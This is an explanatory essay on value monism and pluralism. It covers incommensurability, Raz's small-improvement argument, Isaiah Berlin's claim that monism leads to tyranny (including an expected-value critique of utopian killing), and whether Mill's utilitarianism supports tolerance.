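# Value pluralism, value monism and tolerance: whether believing in many irreducible values favours tolerance or is compatible with totalitarian rule

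## What do value pluralists and value monists disagree about?

In moral philosophy, value monists and value pluralists disagree about how many basic values there are. Monists believe that everything valuable is valuable because of one basic value, such as pleasure. Pluralists believe that there are several basic values, which can't be reduced to one another or to a single deeper value. The dispute became political largely through Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997), a philosopher and historian of ideas at Oxford, who argued that monism encourages tyranny and pluralism supports tolerance. His critics answer that a despot can consistently be a pluralist and that a liberal can consistently be a monist. Part of this disagreement is about history and psychology, but much of it arises because the two sides use the same words in different senses.

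The hedonism of Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, is the standard example of monism, because it values every good as an amount of pleasure. According to the philosopher Ruth Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), a painting's beauty reduces to pleasure if being beautiful consists only in the pleasure the painting gives to the people who look at it. For Bentham, the value of friendship, knowledge and a fair trial reduces to pleasure in the same way. If a town can afford either a library or a free swimming pool, a follower of Bentham asks only which would produce more pleasure, and the correct answer settles the choice.

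A pluralist might list liberty, equality, loyalty and knowledge as separate values. A library is good because people learn things there, and a free pool is good because poor families can swim alongside rich ones. The pluralist thinks these are different kinds of reasons, since knowledge and equality are not both amounts of some third value. On this view, a town that builds the library does not just get more of the same good that the pool would have provided.

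Monists and pluralists can agree that knowledge and equality both matter but disagree about whether there is one basic value or several. Elinor Mason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), calls the claim that there are several "foundational pluralism". She contrasts it with non-foundational pluralism, the view that many different things are good at the level of everyday choice, which almost everyone accepts. A monist can say that reading a book produces knowledge and painting a picture produces beauty, and that both thereby produce some amount of the one basic value. Mason also warns that some monists are monists in name only. A theory may recognise "well-being" as its single value but use the term to cover pleasure, health and a sense of achievement, which are several values.

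Pluralists argue mostly from the experience of choosing. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams pointed out that people can reasonably regret what they gave up even when they chose correctly, which would be odd if the better option simply contained more of the same thing. Thomas Hurka answered for the monists with an example in which one can give either five units of pleasure to Anne or ten to Ben. Ben should get the ten, but one can still regret that Anne gets nothing, even though pleasure is the only value involved. Mason thinks this explains the regret without quite explaining it as *moral* regret, since a hedonist cares how much pleasure there is and not whose it is. Monists also argue that a single basic value explains why other things are valuable, while a bare list of values does not explain why each item is on it. Patricia Marino replies that a simpler explanation is no better if there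 are in fact several basic values. Neither argument is decisive, because regret can have more than one source and simplicity is a virtue only in theories that are also true.

### One basic value, or one set of right answers

Berlin meant something wider by "monism" than Bentham's doctrine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he attributed three assumptions to monists: every genuine question has only one true answer; a dependable path leads to that answer, even if nobody has found it yet; and the true answers are compatible and form a single whole. None of these assumptions involves a master value such as pleasure, so a person could accept all three and still believe in a dozen basic values, as long as those values never conflict.

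"Monism" can mean the belief that there is a single basic value or the belief that there is a single consistent set of right answers about how to live. People often hold both, because measuring everything by one value is an obvious way to get consistent answers, but it is easy to hold either without the other.

Someone might regard liberty, equality and loyalty as distinct and irreducible, but always put liberty first, equality second and loyalty last when they clash. The political theorist George Crowder (2018), in *Pluralism, Kant and Progress*, says that most pluralists would count this view as monism too. His historical example, which Berlin opposed, is the view of Plato and Aristotle that one form of human life is superior to all others and that philosophical contemplation is its supreme value. William Galston (2009), in *Value Pluralism and Its Critics*, draws the same boundary with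 different labels. He holds that a theory is not pluralist if it reduces goods to one measure or ranks them in a comprehensive hierarchy, though he notes that philosophers usually call only the first kind "monistic".

Even if there is only one basic value, there may not be one right answer. Two policies might produce exactly the same amount of pleasure, in which case Bentham's followers could choose either. Pleasure may also have aspects that can't easily be added together. Chang mentions the sharp rush of hearing good news and the slow pleasure of an afternoon on the beach, which some philosophers think can conflict even though both are only pleasure.

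The difference matters for the political argument because Berlin's charge was that rulers who believe in one harmonious answer have an excuse to force it on people. This fits the belief in a single set of right answers fairly well, but it is much less clear that it applies to a hedonist who accepts that different people take pleasure in different things. Showing that a tyrant believed in a final harmony of all values would therefore not show that Bentham's hedonism gives rulers the same excuse.

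### Three strengths of incommensurability

Pluralists usually add that basic values are incommensurable. The idea comes from Greek mathematics. The Pythagoreans discovered that no ratio of whole numbers gives the length of the diagonal of a square whose sides have length 1. Philosophers have since applied the word to several claims about value, and treating a weak claim as a strong one causes much confusion.

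The weakest claim is that values have **no common unit**. There is no scale for values like the one for temperature, so nobody can say that fairness is twenty units more valuable than pleasure. If this is right, a government setting safety rules for factories cannot find the accurate answer by pricing workers' lives and new equipment in the same currency. It could still rank them, for example by always putting lives before equipment, because a ranking needs no unit.

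A stronger claim is that there is **no general ranking rule** either, such as "liberty always comes before equality", that holds in every case. Crowder allows pluralists to rank basic values above trifles, such as adequate nutrition above accuracy in pie-throwing, but he thinks any fixed order among the basic values themselves is implausible as well as unpluralist. Chang argues that even a rule as safe-looking as "human life outranks the pleasure of a fine meal" has exceptions. An emergency-room doctor who could save lives for twenty hours a day, but who works sixteen and spends some of the remaining time over good dinners, has not made a mistake about the value of life.

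The strongest claim is that there is **no reasoned answer even in the particular case**. Suppose a school board must choose between letting parents pick their children's school and mixing rich and poor children in the same classrooms. On this view, even if the board knows everything about the town and its schools, no argument favours either course, and the members can only pick. Berlin called this "plumping". It is uncertain whether he believed that values conflict in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on him, everything he wrote from the 1930s on fits the view that values have no common unit and that no general rule settles conflicts between them, while some of his more dramatic passages suggest that values cannot be compared at all.

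In the sense most political pluralists need, two values are incommensurable when they have no common unit and no general rule ranks one above the other. Chang uses the word only for the lack of a common unit, and calls values "incomparable" when every comparison between them fails. A pluralist can accept that values lack a common unit and a general ranking, and still hold that reason can guide the choice in a particular case. Williams held this view. He called the assumption that reason needs a common measure "at once very powerful and utterly baseless", because people weigh beauty against money without turning either into the other. A city council that refuses a profitable tower because it would block the view of the cathedral can explain its decision, and others can tell the council it is wrong.

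Pluralists have to explain how people can weigh values without a common scale. Thomas Nagel appealed to judgement, the faculty Aristotle called practical wisdom. Stocker proposed asking a broader question. Someone torn between lying on a beach and discussing philosophy, for example, can ask which would be the better way to spend the day. Mason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds neither answer satisfactory. She argues that practical wisdom risks becoming a kind of magical vision, and that a broader category with enough content to fix the weights starts to resemble the master value that pluralists reject. Her objection shows that pluralists need a theory of judgement, but the lack of one is weak evidence that people cannot weigh values this way. The same objection would apply equally to the decisions of judges and doctors.

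There is also a middle position between holding that only one decision is correct and holding that people must simply choose without reasons. Henry Hardy, who edited most of Berlin's essays, argues in *Taking Pluralism Seriously* (2003) that there can be reasons for a decision even if a different one would have been no less rational. Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, similarly described reasons as making options eligible, often more than one at a time. This middle position may be the important one for politics, because an official who accepts it can defend a decision with arguments and still admit that the people who wanted something else were not being unreasonable.

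### The small-improvement argument

Raz also gave the best-known argument that some options cannot be ranked against each other. In his example, a person could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. With an illustrative salary of 80,000 a year for law, neither career seems better after long thought, so perhaps they are equally good.

Suppose the law firm raises its offer from 80,000 to 81,000. The new offer is better than the old one, since the job is the same and the pay is higher. If law at 80,000 and music had been exactly equal, law at 81,000 would be better than music. But it does not seem better, because the chooser is as torn as before. So the two careers were not equal, and neither was better, which means that none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equal) held between them.

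The logic is sound, but a critic can dispute its two premises, that neither career is better with law at 80,000 and that law is still not better at 81,000. Chang reports Donald Regan's reply that either one career is better or they are equal, and we merely find it hard to know which. Suppose a career in music is in fact exactly as good as law at 85,000. Music is then better than law at 80,000 or 81,000. A chooser who could not detect so small a gap would hesitate at both salaries, as Raz describes, and would wrongly conclude that the careers had no ranking.

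Derek Parfit thought that this imprecision would remain even with complete knowledge. It is hard to see how anyone could test this assertion, because nobody has had full knowledge of two lives when only one of them will happen. More information often fails to help, though, which supports Raz. People who have spent years in both professions do not report that the answer became obvious. The argument makes it plausible that some options cannot be ranked as better, worse or equal, but it does not rule out a hidden answer.

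Others agree that the hesitation is no sign of ignorance but explain it differently. Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh set out the main proposals in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. One is that "better than" may be vague and have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so that it is neither true nor false that music is the better career. Chang instead proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Her argument can be applied to the salaries. Law at 10,000 a year is plainly worse than a successful life in music, so at that salary the two are comparable. If the salary then rises by a thousand at a time, each step is a small change in one respect, and Chang thinks such a change can never make two comparable things incomparable. If she is right, the careers are still comparable at 80,000, even though none of the three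 usual relations holds between them. However, arguments that rely on many small steps deserve suspicion, because losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, yet losing enough hairs does.

This disagreement matters for politics because, if Regan is right, there is a correct ranking of careers, and perhaps of whole ways of life, which some authority might claim to have found. If two ways of life are on a par, or if it is indeterminate which is better, no amount of expertise will show that one is better. Pluralism could still be true even if Regan is right about Raz's example, since, as Andersson and Hsieh point out, a belief in several values does not by itself entail that any of them are incommensurable.

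### Relativism, subjectivism and disagreement

Critics have often taken pluralism for relativism, the view that values are valid only relative to a culture or a person. Leo Strauss made this complaint against Berlin in 1961, as did Arnaldo Momigliano, a classicist and friend of Berlin's, in 1976. Most pluralists reject the complaint. Galston states that the distinction between good and evil is "objective and rationally defensible", and Berlin thought that all human beings share enough of a moral core to condemn slavery and ritual murder wherever they occur.

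Berlin liked to distinguish pluralism from relativism with an example about coffee. You like yours black, I like mine white, and there is nothing more to say. He thought a relativist speaks of human sacrifice in the same way, whereas pluralists believe that people can understand one another's values, including values they do not live by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Berlin observes that the example does not quite work, because someone who takes milk can easily understand a taste for black coffee. Steven Lukes offers a better test by asking whether each view leaves room for moral conflict. He sums up relativism as "Liberalism for the liberals, cannibalism for the cannibals", meaning that each value binds only the people who hold it, so the values do not conflict. For pluralists the conflict remains, because values such as justice and mercy can both apply to the same judge's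 decision about the same prisoner.

Subjectivists hold that values depend on what people want or feel, which leaves open how many values there are. Someone who thinks that things become valuable only by being desired has one source of value and looks more like a monist than a pluralist. Nor do people who think value is independent of our wishes agree on the number: the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore believed in a single property of goodness, while W. D. Ross believed in several basic duties. Berlin is harder to place, since he described values both as human creations and as objective. If he meant only that people do in fact pursue these values, the relativist can agree with him. His argument that human nature makes some things, including liberty, good for everyone is a stronger case for objectivity.

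Pluralism also does not follow from the fact that people disagree. Two followers of Bentham could disagree about whether banning alcohol increases total pleasure while both believing that only pleasure matters. And values can conflict even in a village where everyone agrees, for example when a shopkeeper must choose between hiring a nephew and hiring the better applicant.

The village illustrates a distinction that much of the political debate blurs, between one person holding many values and many people holding different values. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who could join the Free French Forces in England or stay at home with a mother who needed him. Nobody was disagreeing with the student, since both claims were his own. By contrast, a street might have a strict Catholic in one house, a follower of Bentham in the next and an orthodox Marxist across the road. The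 street would be very diverse, but possibly none of its residents would be a value pluralist.

Journalists would call that street part of a "pluralist society", but Hardy finds this usage too weak because it means little more than a tolerant society with a mixture of cultures and interests. He does see a connection with value pluralism, since if basic values are many and have no fixed order, one would expect different cultures to order them differently, and they do. But the connection is loose in both directions. Diversity can come from rival monisms, and, as Mason notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can defend the toleration of different creeds without believing in plural values. Anyone who argues from "there are many basic values" to "the state should leave many ways of life alone" needs further argument to connect the two.

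### Tolerance, liberalism and two kinds of unfree rule

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, people tolerate something when they judge it negatively, have the power to suppress it, and deliberately choose not to. A slave who puts up with his master is therefore not tolerating him, because he lacks the power to stop him. A ruler who has no interest in what his subjects believe is indifferent rather than tolerant. Andrew Jason Cohen (2013), in *Toleration*, remarks that lovers of Brahms do not tolerate his music, since they approve of it.

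Tolerance also has limits, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on toleration places where the reasons for rejecting a practice become stronger than the reasons for putting up with it. A tolerant person can therefore have firm moral views, and needs some, since people can tolerate only what they object to.

Tolerating something requires objecting to it, which complicates the simple argument that pluralism leads to tolerance. A pluralist might come to see that a neighbour's life of prayer and obedience serves real values, as good in their way as her own freedom and curiosity. If she then stops objecting to that life, she no longer tolerates it but feels a kind of appreciation for it. Appreciation may be good and may keep the peace, but it doesn't help her live with a neighbour whose way of life she still finds cruel or stupid, which is when she needs tolerance.

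Liberalism is a view about political institutions. Liberals want individual liberty to have strong protection against the state and the majority, which *Value pluralism does not support liberalism* describes as "wide guarantees of individual liberty". A ruler can be tolerant without offering such guarantees. The Indian emperor Ashoka called for official religious toleration in the third century BCE, but a successor could withdraw it. An argument that persuades a ruler to be tolerant may therefore not be enough to establish liberalism.

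Authoritarian rule suppresses political opposition but may leave much of private life alone. A junta that bans parties and closes newspapers may not care how people worship or whom they marry. Totalitarian rule claims authority over every part of life, including belief, in the name of one official goal or doctrine. Berlin had the Communist and Nazi movements in mind when he wrote about people who claim to liberate others by subjecting them to some larger entity. Not everyone separates the two terms, and Hardy lists Communism and Fascism as authoritarian systems. The distinction matters here because a pluralist might have good arguments against a state that dictates belief but much weaker ones against a junta that only suppresses opposition.

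A totalitarian state is not monist by definition, because its one official doctrine can contain several values. A party may, for example, demand obedience to a programme that openly trades liberty for equality and national strength. Arguments and cases are needed to establish whether a totalitarian regime needs monism, in either sense of the word.

"Leads to" is also ambiguous. It may mean that one belief logically entails another, or only that people who hold the first tend to end up holding the second. Berlin mostly claimed the looser connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on him refers to a "natural affinity" between his pluralism and his liberalism, but notes that he sometimes came close to claiming entailment. Hardy, his sympathetic editor, doubts that pluralism strictly entails a liberal attitude and wonders what else would be needed.

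Does monism lead to intolerance, and does pluralism lead to tolerance? A yes to one question would not settle the other, because monism might be dangerous even if pluralism offered no protection.

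## Why did Isaiah Berlin think that monism leads to tyranny?

Berlin blamed the mass killings of the twentieth century mainly on the conviction that the central questions of human life have one true answer, which leaders can discover and put into practice. He said so in *A Message to the 21st Century* (2014), a short statement of his views written for a degree ceremony in Toronto in 1994, though he accepted that fear, greed and tribal hatred had also played their part in the crimes of Lenin, Stalin, Hitler, Mao and Pol Pot. The fullest version of the argument is in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), which he first gave as a lecture at Oxford in 1958. He returned to it thirty years later in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, an address that The New York Review of Books printed in March 1988.

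### What a monist has to believe

In the 1988 address, Berlin said that almost everyone he read as a student shared the three assumptions of monism: that each question has one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that the true answers are compatible with one another. Socrates hoped that reason would bring the same certainty about how to live as it had about the size of the moon. Jews, Christians and Muslims believed that God had revealed the answers, while eighteenth-century admirers of Newton expected to find them by observation and experiment. Hegel and Marx thought that the answers would emerge only through centuries of conflict, but they still expected history to end happily.

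Monists thought logic guaranteed that the true answers to moral questions would be compatible, because one truth cannot contradict another. On this view, if "be just" and "be merciful" are both correct, they cannot conflict. The argument is weak because justice and mercy are goods, not statements. "Justice and mercy both matter" can be true without contradiction even though a judge who shows mercy to a thief gives up some justice.

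None of the three assumptions implies that anyone has the answers. Berlin said in his 1988 address that a monist may think people are too stupid, weak or sinful ever to find them, and that only the angels or God know them. Such a monist has no programme to impose on anyone.

In 1958 Berlin had listed stronger assumptions: that all people have one true purpose, which is to direct themselves by reason; that the ends of all rational beings form a single pattern, which some people may see more clearly than others; that conflict arises only because some people are not rational enough; and that once everyone is rational, everyone will obey the same laws and be wholly free. The political theorist Jason Ferrell, in *Isaiah Berlin on Monism*, notes that Berlin's essay on utopias also adds the Socratic doctrine that virtue is knowledge to the usual three premises. If human nature has a fixed purpose,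 whoever knows that purpose also knows what everybody ought to do. These additions matter because they extend monism from a view about answers to the view that some people know better than others what everyone really wants.

### How coercion becomes liberation

Berlin's 1958 argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of liberty. Negative liberty is the area within which a person can act without interference from other people. Positive liberty is being one's own master. Berlin regarded both as genuine values, but he thought positive liberty was easier to distort, because the idea of mastering oneself suggests two selves, one that commands and one that must obey.

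A smoker who wants to give up may say that the craving is not really her. A friend who hides her cigarettes is then helping her to do what she really wants, and she may thank him for it. Berlin's worry was about what happens when a government takes the friend's place and a theory about human nature takes the place of the smoker's own stated wish. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. All true values can be realised together in one final harmony.
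2. Some people know the way to this harmony and others do not.
3. Every rational person wants the harmony, so those who resist are mistaken about what they truly want.
4. People are free when they do what they truly want.
5. Therefore, forcing those who resist to follow the plan sets them free.

The smoker had said that she wanted to stop, but a peasant who hides his grain from the party has not. The party attributes the wish to him because, according to its theory, a rational peasant would have it. Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good sometimes benefits them. He objected to treating what someone *would* choose, if he were wiser or more rational, as what he *does* choose, which he called a "monstrous impersonation". A ruler who believes he is liberating people sees no loss of freedom to weigh against what they gain, as he would have to if he admitted to coercing them.

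Kant's case shows that the step from monism to tyranny depends heavily on the claim that some people know better than others. He thought that reason prescribes the same moral law to everyone, yet he also held that nobody may force his own idea of happiness on another person. These views are compatible because Kant thought that every human being is capable of moral reasoning, so there are no moral experts. According to Berlin, Kant made room for such experts when he turned to politics and conceded that a law takes away none of my rational freedom if I would approve it as a rational being. A legislator who wants to know what rational people would approve can consult only his own reason, and he may then conclude that anyone who disagrees is irrational. Johann Gottlieb Fichte began as a follower of Kant but came to describe compulsion as a kind of education. A legislator who remembers that his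 own reason can fail need not accept Fichte's view.

Auguste Comte, the French philosopher who wanted a science of society, reached a similar result without appealing to freedom. If we do not allow free thinking in chemistry or biology, he asked, why should we allow it in morals or politics? Berlin thought Comte had bluntly stated what rationalist politics had implied since the Greeks. Yet chemistry is an odd example, because chemists believe their questions have right answers but do not use force against colleagues who get them wrong, and they often discover errors by letting people argue. Comte's conclusion follows only if the experts already have the answers and have nothing to learn from dissent.

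Berlin admitted that someone could distort negative liberty in the same way, by declaring that the self others must leave alone is the "real" one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on him, he later regretted saying so little about the evils defended in the name of negative liberty, such as exploitation under laissez-faire capitalism. Crowder (2017), in *The Philosophy of History*, adds that Berlin came to think he had been too hostile to the ideal of authentic self-direction.

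Berlin therefore argues against forced liberation mainly by rejecting two beliefs, that all true ends harmonise and that a person's real self may be something larger, such as a nation, a class or a church. The second belief can do harm without the first. A nationalist might think that national glory and individual happiness will always conflict, yet still treat the nation as its members' true self and sacrifice them to it.

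### The Jacobins, the Communists and the Nazis

The Jacobins, the radicals who ruled France during the Terror of 1793–94, were one of Berlin's examples. He described their revolution as an outburst of desire for collective self-direction, in which many of the French felt liberated as a nation even though many of them lost much of their individual freedom. The reasoning came from Rousseau, who argued that a citizen who surrenders himself to everybody surrenders himself to nobody in particular, and so has no master.

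The liberal writer Benjamin Constant replied that transferring unlimited power from a king to the people merely shifts the burden of slavery. Berlin quoted this reply with approval, but Constant blamed a different cause of tyranny. He thought unlimited power was dangerous whatever its holders believed. If he was right, a country could have a Terror without monism, and could avoid one by limiting the government's powers, even if its people remained monists.

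Berlin's main example was Soviet communism. He said that Lenin taught, consistently, that if his methods could create a just, free and happy society, then any methods at all were permissible. The political theorist Alicia Steinmetz (2024) reconstructs Berlin's longer account in *Isaiah Berlin's Liberal Reformation*. Lenin began with the Enlightenment's hope that education and a more equal economy would allow people to solve their problems rationally, but in practice he governed much like the reactionaries who thought people were stupid and unruly and needed a small band of organisers to control them. Berlin also thought that Russian intellectuals had felt inferior to western Europe since the time of Peter the Great, and were eager to act on any idea that seemed to give them a historical purpose. On this account monism was only part of the explanation, because readers elsewhere had responded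 more calmly to the same books.

Nazism fits the argument less well. Steinmetz notes that Berlin wrote relatively little about fascism, which he traced to a reaction against the Enlightenment. His main example was Joseph de Maistre, a Catholic opponent of the French Revolution, who thought that human beings were incurably corrupt and would always need authority and hierarchy. Maistre was therefore not promising mankind a final harmony. Berlin tried to include the Nazis by saying that some armed prophets want to save only their own race. But in *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism* (1998), an extract from his last essay, he explained their crimes by false beliefs about the facts, such as the belief that some human beings are subhuman. Someone could accept or reject that belief whether they were a monist or a pluralist.

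### The price of the omelette

Berlin had another argument, which does not depend on the claim that coercion sets people free. He said in the 1988 address that if a final solution to human problems is possible, no sacrifice could be too great to achieve it. He attributed this faith to Lenin, Trotsky and Mao. People who reason this way can justify killing by the happiness it is supposed to bring to future generations.

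The reasoning is a calculation, although Berlin did not put numbers to it. Let *V* be the value of the ideal society, with one life as the unit. Let *p* be the amount by which a policy raises the chance of reaching that society, and *C* the number of people the policy will kill. A planner who cares only about expected totals will approve the policy whenever

*C* < *p* × *V*.

Suppose the ideal society is worth a billion lives and the policy adds 1 per cent to the chance of reaching it. Then *p* × *V* is 0.01 × 1,000,000,000, or ten million. The planner will accept any number of deaths up to ten million, even though the policy will probably achieve nothing. The limit changes with the assumptions:

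| Assumption | Chance added | Value in lives | Limit on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 1 billion | 10 million |
| A smaller prize | 1% | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Certain success | 100% | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Peaceful reform already offers 0.9% of the 1% | 0.1% | 1 billion | 1 million |
| A harmony that lasts for ever | 1% | unlimited | none |

The danger comes mostly from how valuable the ideal society is supposed to be. Berlin emphasised certainty, but a planner who values the ideal highly enough can seriously doubt that a policy will achieve it and still approve a massacre. Certainty is also dangerous because it leads people to ignore the chance of making things worse. Suppose the ideal society is worth a billion lives, and a policy has a 1 per cent chance of producing it and a 2 per cent chance of producing a disaster as bad as the ideal is good. The expected result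 is 10 million lives gained minus 20 million lost, a net loss of 10 million before counting the people whom the policy kills directly.

This is close to Berlin's advice in 1988. He did not rule out drastic action, but he wanted those who took it to remember that they might be mistaken, because revolutions and wars seldom have the consequences people expect. He also quoted the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who thought an infinitely remote goal was a trap, because the deaths are certain and happen now, while the society that is supposed to justify them may never arrive.

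A perfect society could justify unlimited killing only if it lasted forever. If it would last fifty years before new troubles began, its value would be finite, and at some point the killing would do more harm than the society did good. Berlin thought that every solution creates new needs and problems, so that the children of people who escaped poverty want things their parents never thought of. Infinite value also makes the calculation useless for choosing between methods. A 1 per cent chance of an infinite good has infinite expected value, but so does a chance a million times smaller. A peaceful campaign with almost no hope of success therefore has the same expected value as the massacre, and the planner needs some other reason to prefer killing.

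The planner also needs a right to coerce. In her calculation, she treats lives as interchangeable and assumes that she may sacrifice other people's. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill the innocent for the sake of a better total will refuse to do so, whatever the values of *p* and *V*. Berlin's Lenin had no such scruple, and if he had, the arithmetic would not have led to any deaths.

### What monism adds to the calculation

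Monism alone does not imply the enormous prize, the certainty, the finality or the right to coerce. A monist believes that a perfect way of life exists, but she may think that her own country is already close to it and that little remains to gain. She may believe, as Berlin allowed, that human beings will never know the true answers. She may also include an absolute rule against killing the innocent among those answers, since such a rule can be part of a single consistent set.

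Finality is the idea most closely connected with monism. If all true values are compatible, no conflict of principle would disturb a perfect society. But ambition, famine or bad luck could still destroy it. Plato, the first great monist in Berlin's account, described in the *Republic* how even his ideal city would eventually decay.

Monism removes one reason for caution. Pluralists expect every social order to sacrifice something of value, so they have to ask what a promised perfect society would lack. For example, if complete equality is impossible without heavy restrictions on liberty, a completely equal society is worth less than its supporters say. Crowder separates Berlin's objection that the idea of a perfect society is dangerous from his objection that it is incoherent because some great goods cannot exist together. Someone who accepts the second objection will not believe that a society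 could contain every good.

However, an outcome can be enormously valuable without containing every good. Preventing a plague that would kill a billion people is valuable whether or not all values are compatible, and raising the chance of preventing it by one percentage point would save ten million lives in expectation. Pluralists can make this calculation too, and they will reach the same figure if they think that lives are interchangeable.

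A pluralist can also come to accept unlimited sacrifice without any calculation. A minister in a country at war might regard liberty, justice and national survival as separate basic values, none of which can make up for the loss of another, and give survival absolute priority. She would then accept any loss of liberty, and any number of unjust executions, for the smallest increase in the chance that the nation survives. Unlike Berlin's revolutionaries, she wouldn't tell her prisoners that they are really free, and she might regret what she does to them, but she would still imprison them.

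Berlin's defenders can object that the minister isn't a pluralist, since pluralists reject any fixed ranking of basic values. That is fair if she thinks survival always comes first, but she may think so only for the duration of the war. Pluralists generally allow particular circumstances to settle which value should come first. Crowder repeats an example from Berlin and Bernard Williams, in which a trial judge should put justice before loyalty, while a parent at her child's football match should put loyalty first. The minister is making the same kind of judgement about a war. She may be judging badly, but her mistake would be about how desperate the situation is and how much it permits, not about how many values there are.

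Berlin was aware of this danger. In his 1994 message he asked what could restrain fanatical champions of a single value, who tend to trample on all others. He immediately compared them to tyrants with their eyes on a golden future, as if the two were the same. The minister's case shows that they are different, since she has no golden future in mind and wants only to avoid defeat.

### A claim about logic, history or psychology?

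Berlin's argument fails logically because the premises that lead to tyranny do not follow from monism, but he mostly did not present it as a logical argument. In his 1958 lecture he described the steps from Kant's ethics to the authoritarian state as, "if not logically valid", at least "historically and psychologically intelligible". He also said that positive liberty had historically lent itself more easily to abuse, and that a single standard will lead to barbarities "provided it is inflexible enough". Thirty years later he still allowed for exceptions, writing that forcing people into dogmatic schemes is "almost always" the road to inhumanity.

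Berlin was less careful when he summed up his views. In 1994 he wrote that the search for a single ideal "invariably leads to coercion". In his last essay he called the rule of those who know over those who do not the "consequence" of monism, and placed it "at the root of every extremism". These claims are hard to reconcile with a monist who believes that only the angels know the answers. Ferrell, who is sympathetic to Berlin, accepts that there may be no reason in principle why monism must end in tyranny, and treats Berlin's account as a set of warnings that rationalists should heed.

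Berlin's own evidence weakens his argument as a historical explanation. He found monism in the Greek philosophers, in Judaism and Christianity, in the Renaissance and in the Enlightenment. If nearly everyone in the Western tradition held the belief for more than two thousand years, it cannot by itself explain why the Soviet terror happened in Russia in the 1930s and not in Britain in the 1850s. His list of philosophers who believed in objective reason includes both Fichte, with his rigidly centralised state, and the English philosopher T. H. Green, whose liberalism Berlin called mild and humane, so something other than the shared belief must account for the difference between them. Monism could still have been one necessary part of a larger cause, but Berlin did not compare monist and non-monist governments with similar powers facing similar crises, which he would have needed to do to establish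 that.

The psychological claim is more plausible. Berlin was trying to explain how people who thought of themselves as humane could order killings with what he called a "tranquil conscience". An official who believes that all good things will be reconciled in the end can tell himself that the harm he does is temporary and that his victims' grandchildren will be grateful. He could not console himself in this way if he believed that some losses are permanent, although fear or ambition may still lead him to sign the same orders. Berlin offered little evidence of what such officials actually thought beyond the doctrines of their leaders, so he did not show how often the belief affected their decisions.

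## Can a value monist be tolerant?

One of the most famous defences of free speech appeals to a single basic value. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill based his case on utility, which he called "the ultimate appeal on all ethical questions", rather than on abstract rights. He argued from this that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to other people, never for the adult's own good. So at least one professed monist was tolerant. It is harder to say whether his tolerance followed from his monism, and how easily he could have found reasons to give that tolerance up.

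### Mill's argument from human error

Mill argued that people who silence a true opinion lose the chance to correct an error, and that people who silence a false one lose the clearer grasp of their own view that comes from having to defend it. Censors cannot be sure whether the opinion they are silencing is true, so Mill thought that anyone who silences discussion assumes he is infallible.

Mill raised an objection to his own argument. Governments act on fallible judgement when they levy bad taxes and fight unjust wars, yet nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight, so perhaps they may also ban a doctrine that they honestly believe to be dangerous. Mill answered that we are entitled to rely on a belief only because people have been free to refute it and have failed. A government that forbids people to challenge a belief destroys its own grounds for confidence in it. People can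 still criticise a bad tax, but a ban on an opinion silences those who could show that the ban was a mistake. This is a good reason to think suppression riskier than taxation, but it does not prove that suppression is always wrong.

A censor might say that he bans a doctrine because it does harm, without judging whether it is true. Mill replied that "the usefulness of an opinion is itself matter of opinion", and needs open discussion as much as its truth does. A man accused of spreading a harmful doctrine will often want to defend it as true, but the censor won't consider that defence.

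Mill extended the argument from opinions to ways of life, which he thought people should test through "experiments of living". He gave several reasons for not simply following custom, which can be applied to a young man whose family has farmed for two hundred years. The family's experience may be too narrow to show that farming is a good life. Farming may be a good life but not suit him. Even if it would suit him, he exercises no judgement if he farms only because his father did. Only the first reason depends on ignorance about what is good. A hedonist can easily accept the second, since different people enjoy different things. The third makes choosing for oneself part of living well.

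Mill's talk of experiments creates a difficulty, because experiments can end. He wrote that diversity is a good "until mankind are much more capable than at present" of seeing every side of the truth, and a government might announce that this day had come. The Crooked Timber blog post *Liberalism as Pluralism* (2008) doubts that Mill expected the experiments to converge on one confirmed theory of the good, but concedes that he tends to write as if he did. His other two reasons would still hold if such a theory were found. The farmer's son would still differ from his father, and would still gain something by making up his own mind.

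Mill also excluded children from his principle, along with peoples he called "barbarians", for whom he thought despotism was legitimate if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. Until people could improve through free discussion, he wrote, the best they could hope for was to obey an Akbar or a Charlemagne. The exception follows from his premises, since discussion that improves nobody has less utility. But it also let Mill, who worked for the East India Company, exempt colonial rulers from the doubts he demanded of everyone else. If a censor in London is too fallible to decide which opinions the English may hear, an official in Calcutta is surely too fallible to decide that Indians cannot learn from argument. The political theorist Alex Zakaras remarks in *A Liberal Pluralism* (2013) that Bentham saw the evils of colonialism more clearly, so the stricter monist was the better defender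 of liberty on this question.

### Was Mill really a monist?

Berlin admired Mill and tried to claim him as a pluralist. According to Zakaras, Berlin argued in his lecture *John Stuart Mill and the Ends of Life* (1959) that Mill had stretched the word "happiness" to cover love, justice, liberty, power, beauty, knowledge and self-sacrifice. People want these things for their own sake, some of them conflict, and Mill gave no clear ranking. On this reading, Mill remained a utilitarian only in name, partly to appease his father. He would then be the kind of theorist Mason warned about, whose single value is really a list.

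Berlin's reading of Mill as a pluralist has some support in *On Liberty*, where Mill complains that most people see no "intrinsic worth" in individual spontaneity, as if it were a second basic value. But Mill also calls individuality an element of well-being, so a monist can count it as part of happiness. Zakaras thinks Mill would almost certainly have rejected the pluralism Berlin found in him, because Mill believed that utility could in principle settle conflicts between goods, however hard it was to apply. In *Ile pluralizmu w liberalizmie* (2016), a Polish comparison of Mill and Berlin, Kamil Aksiuto also denies that Mill was a value pluralist. The evidence favours calling Mill a monist, though one whose measure of value was rather loose.

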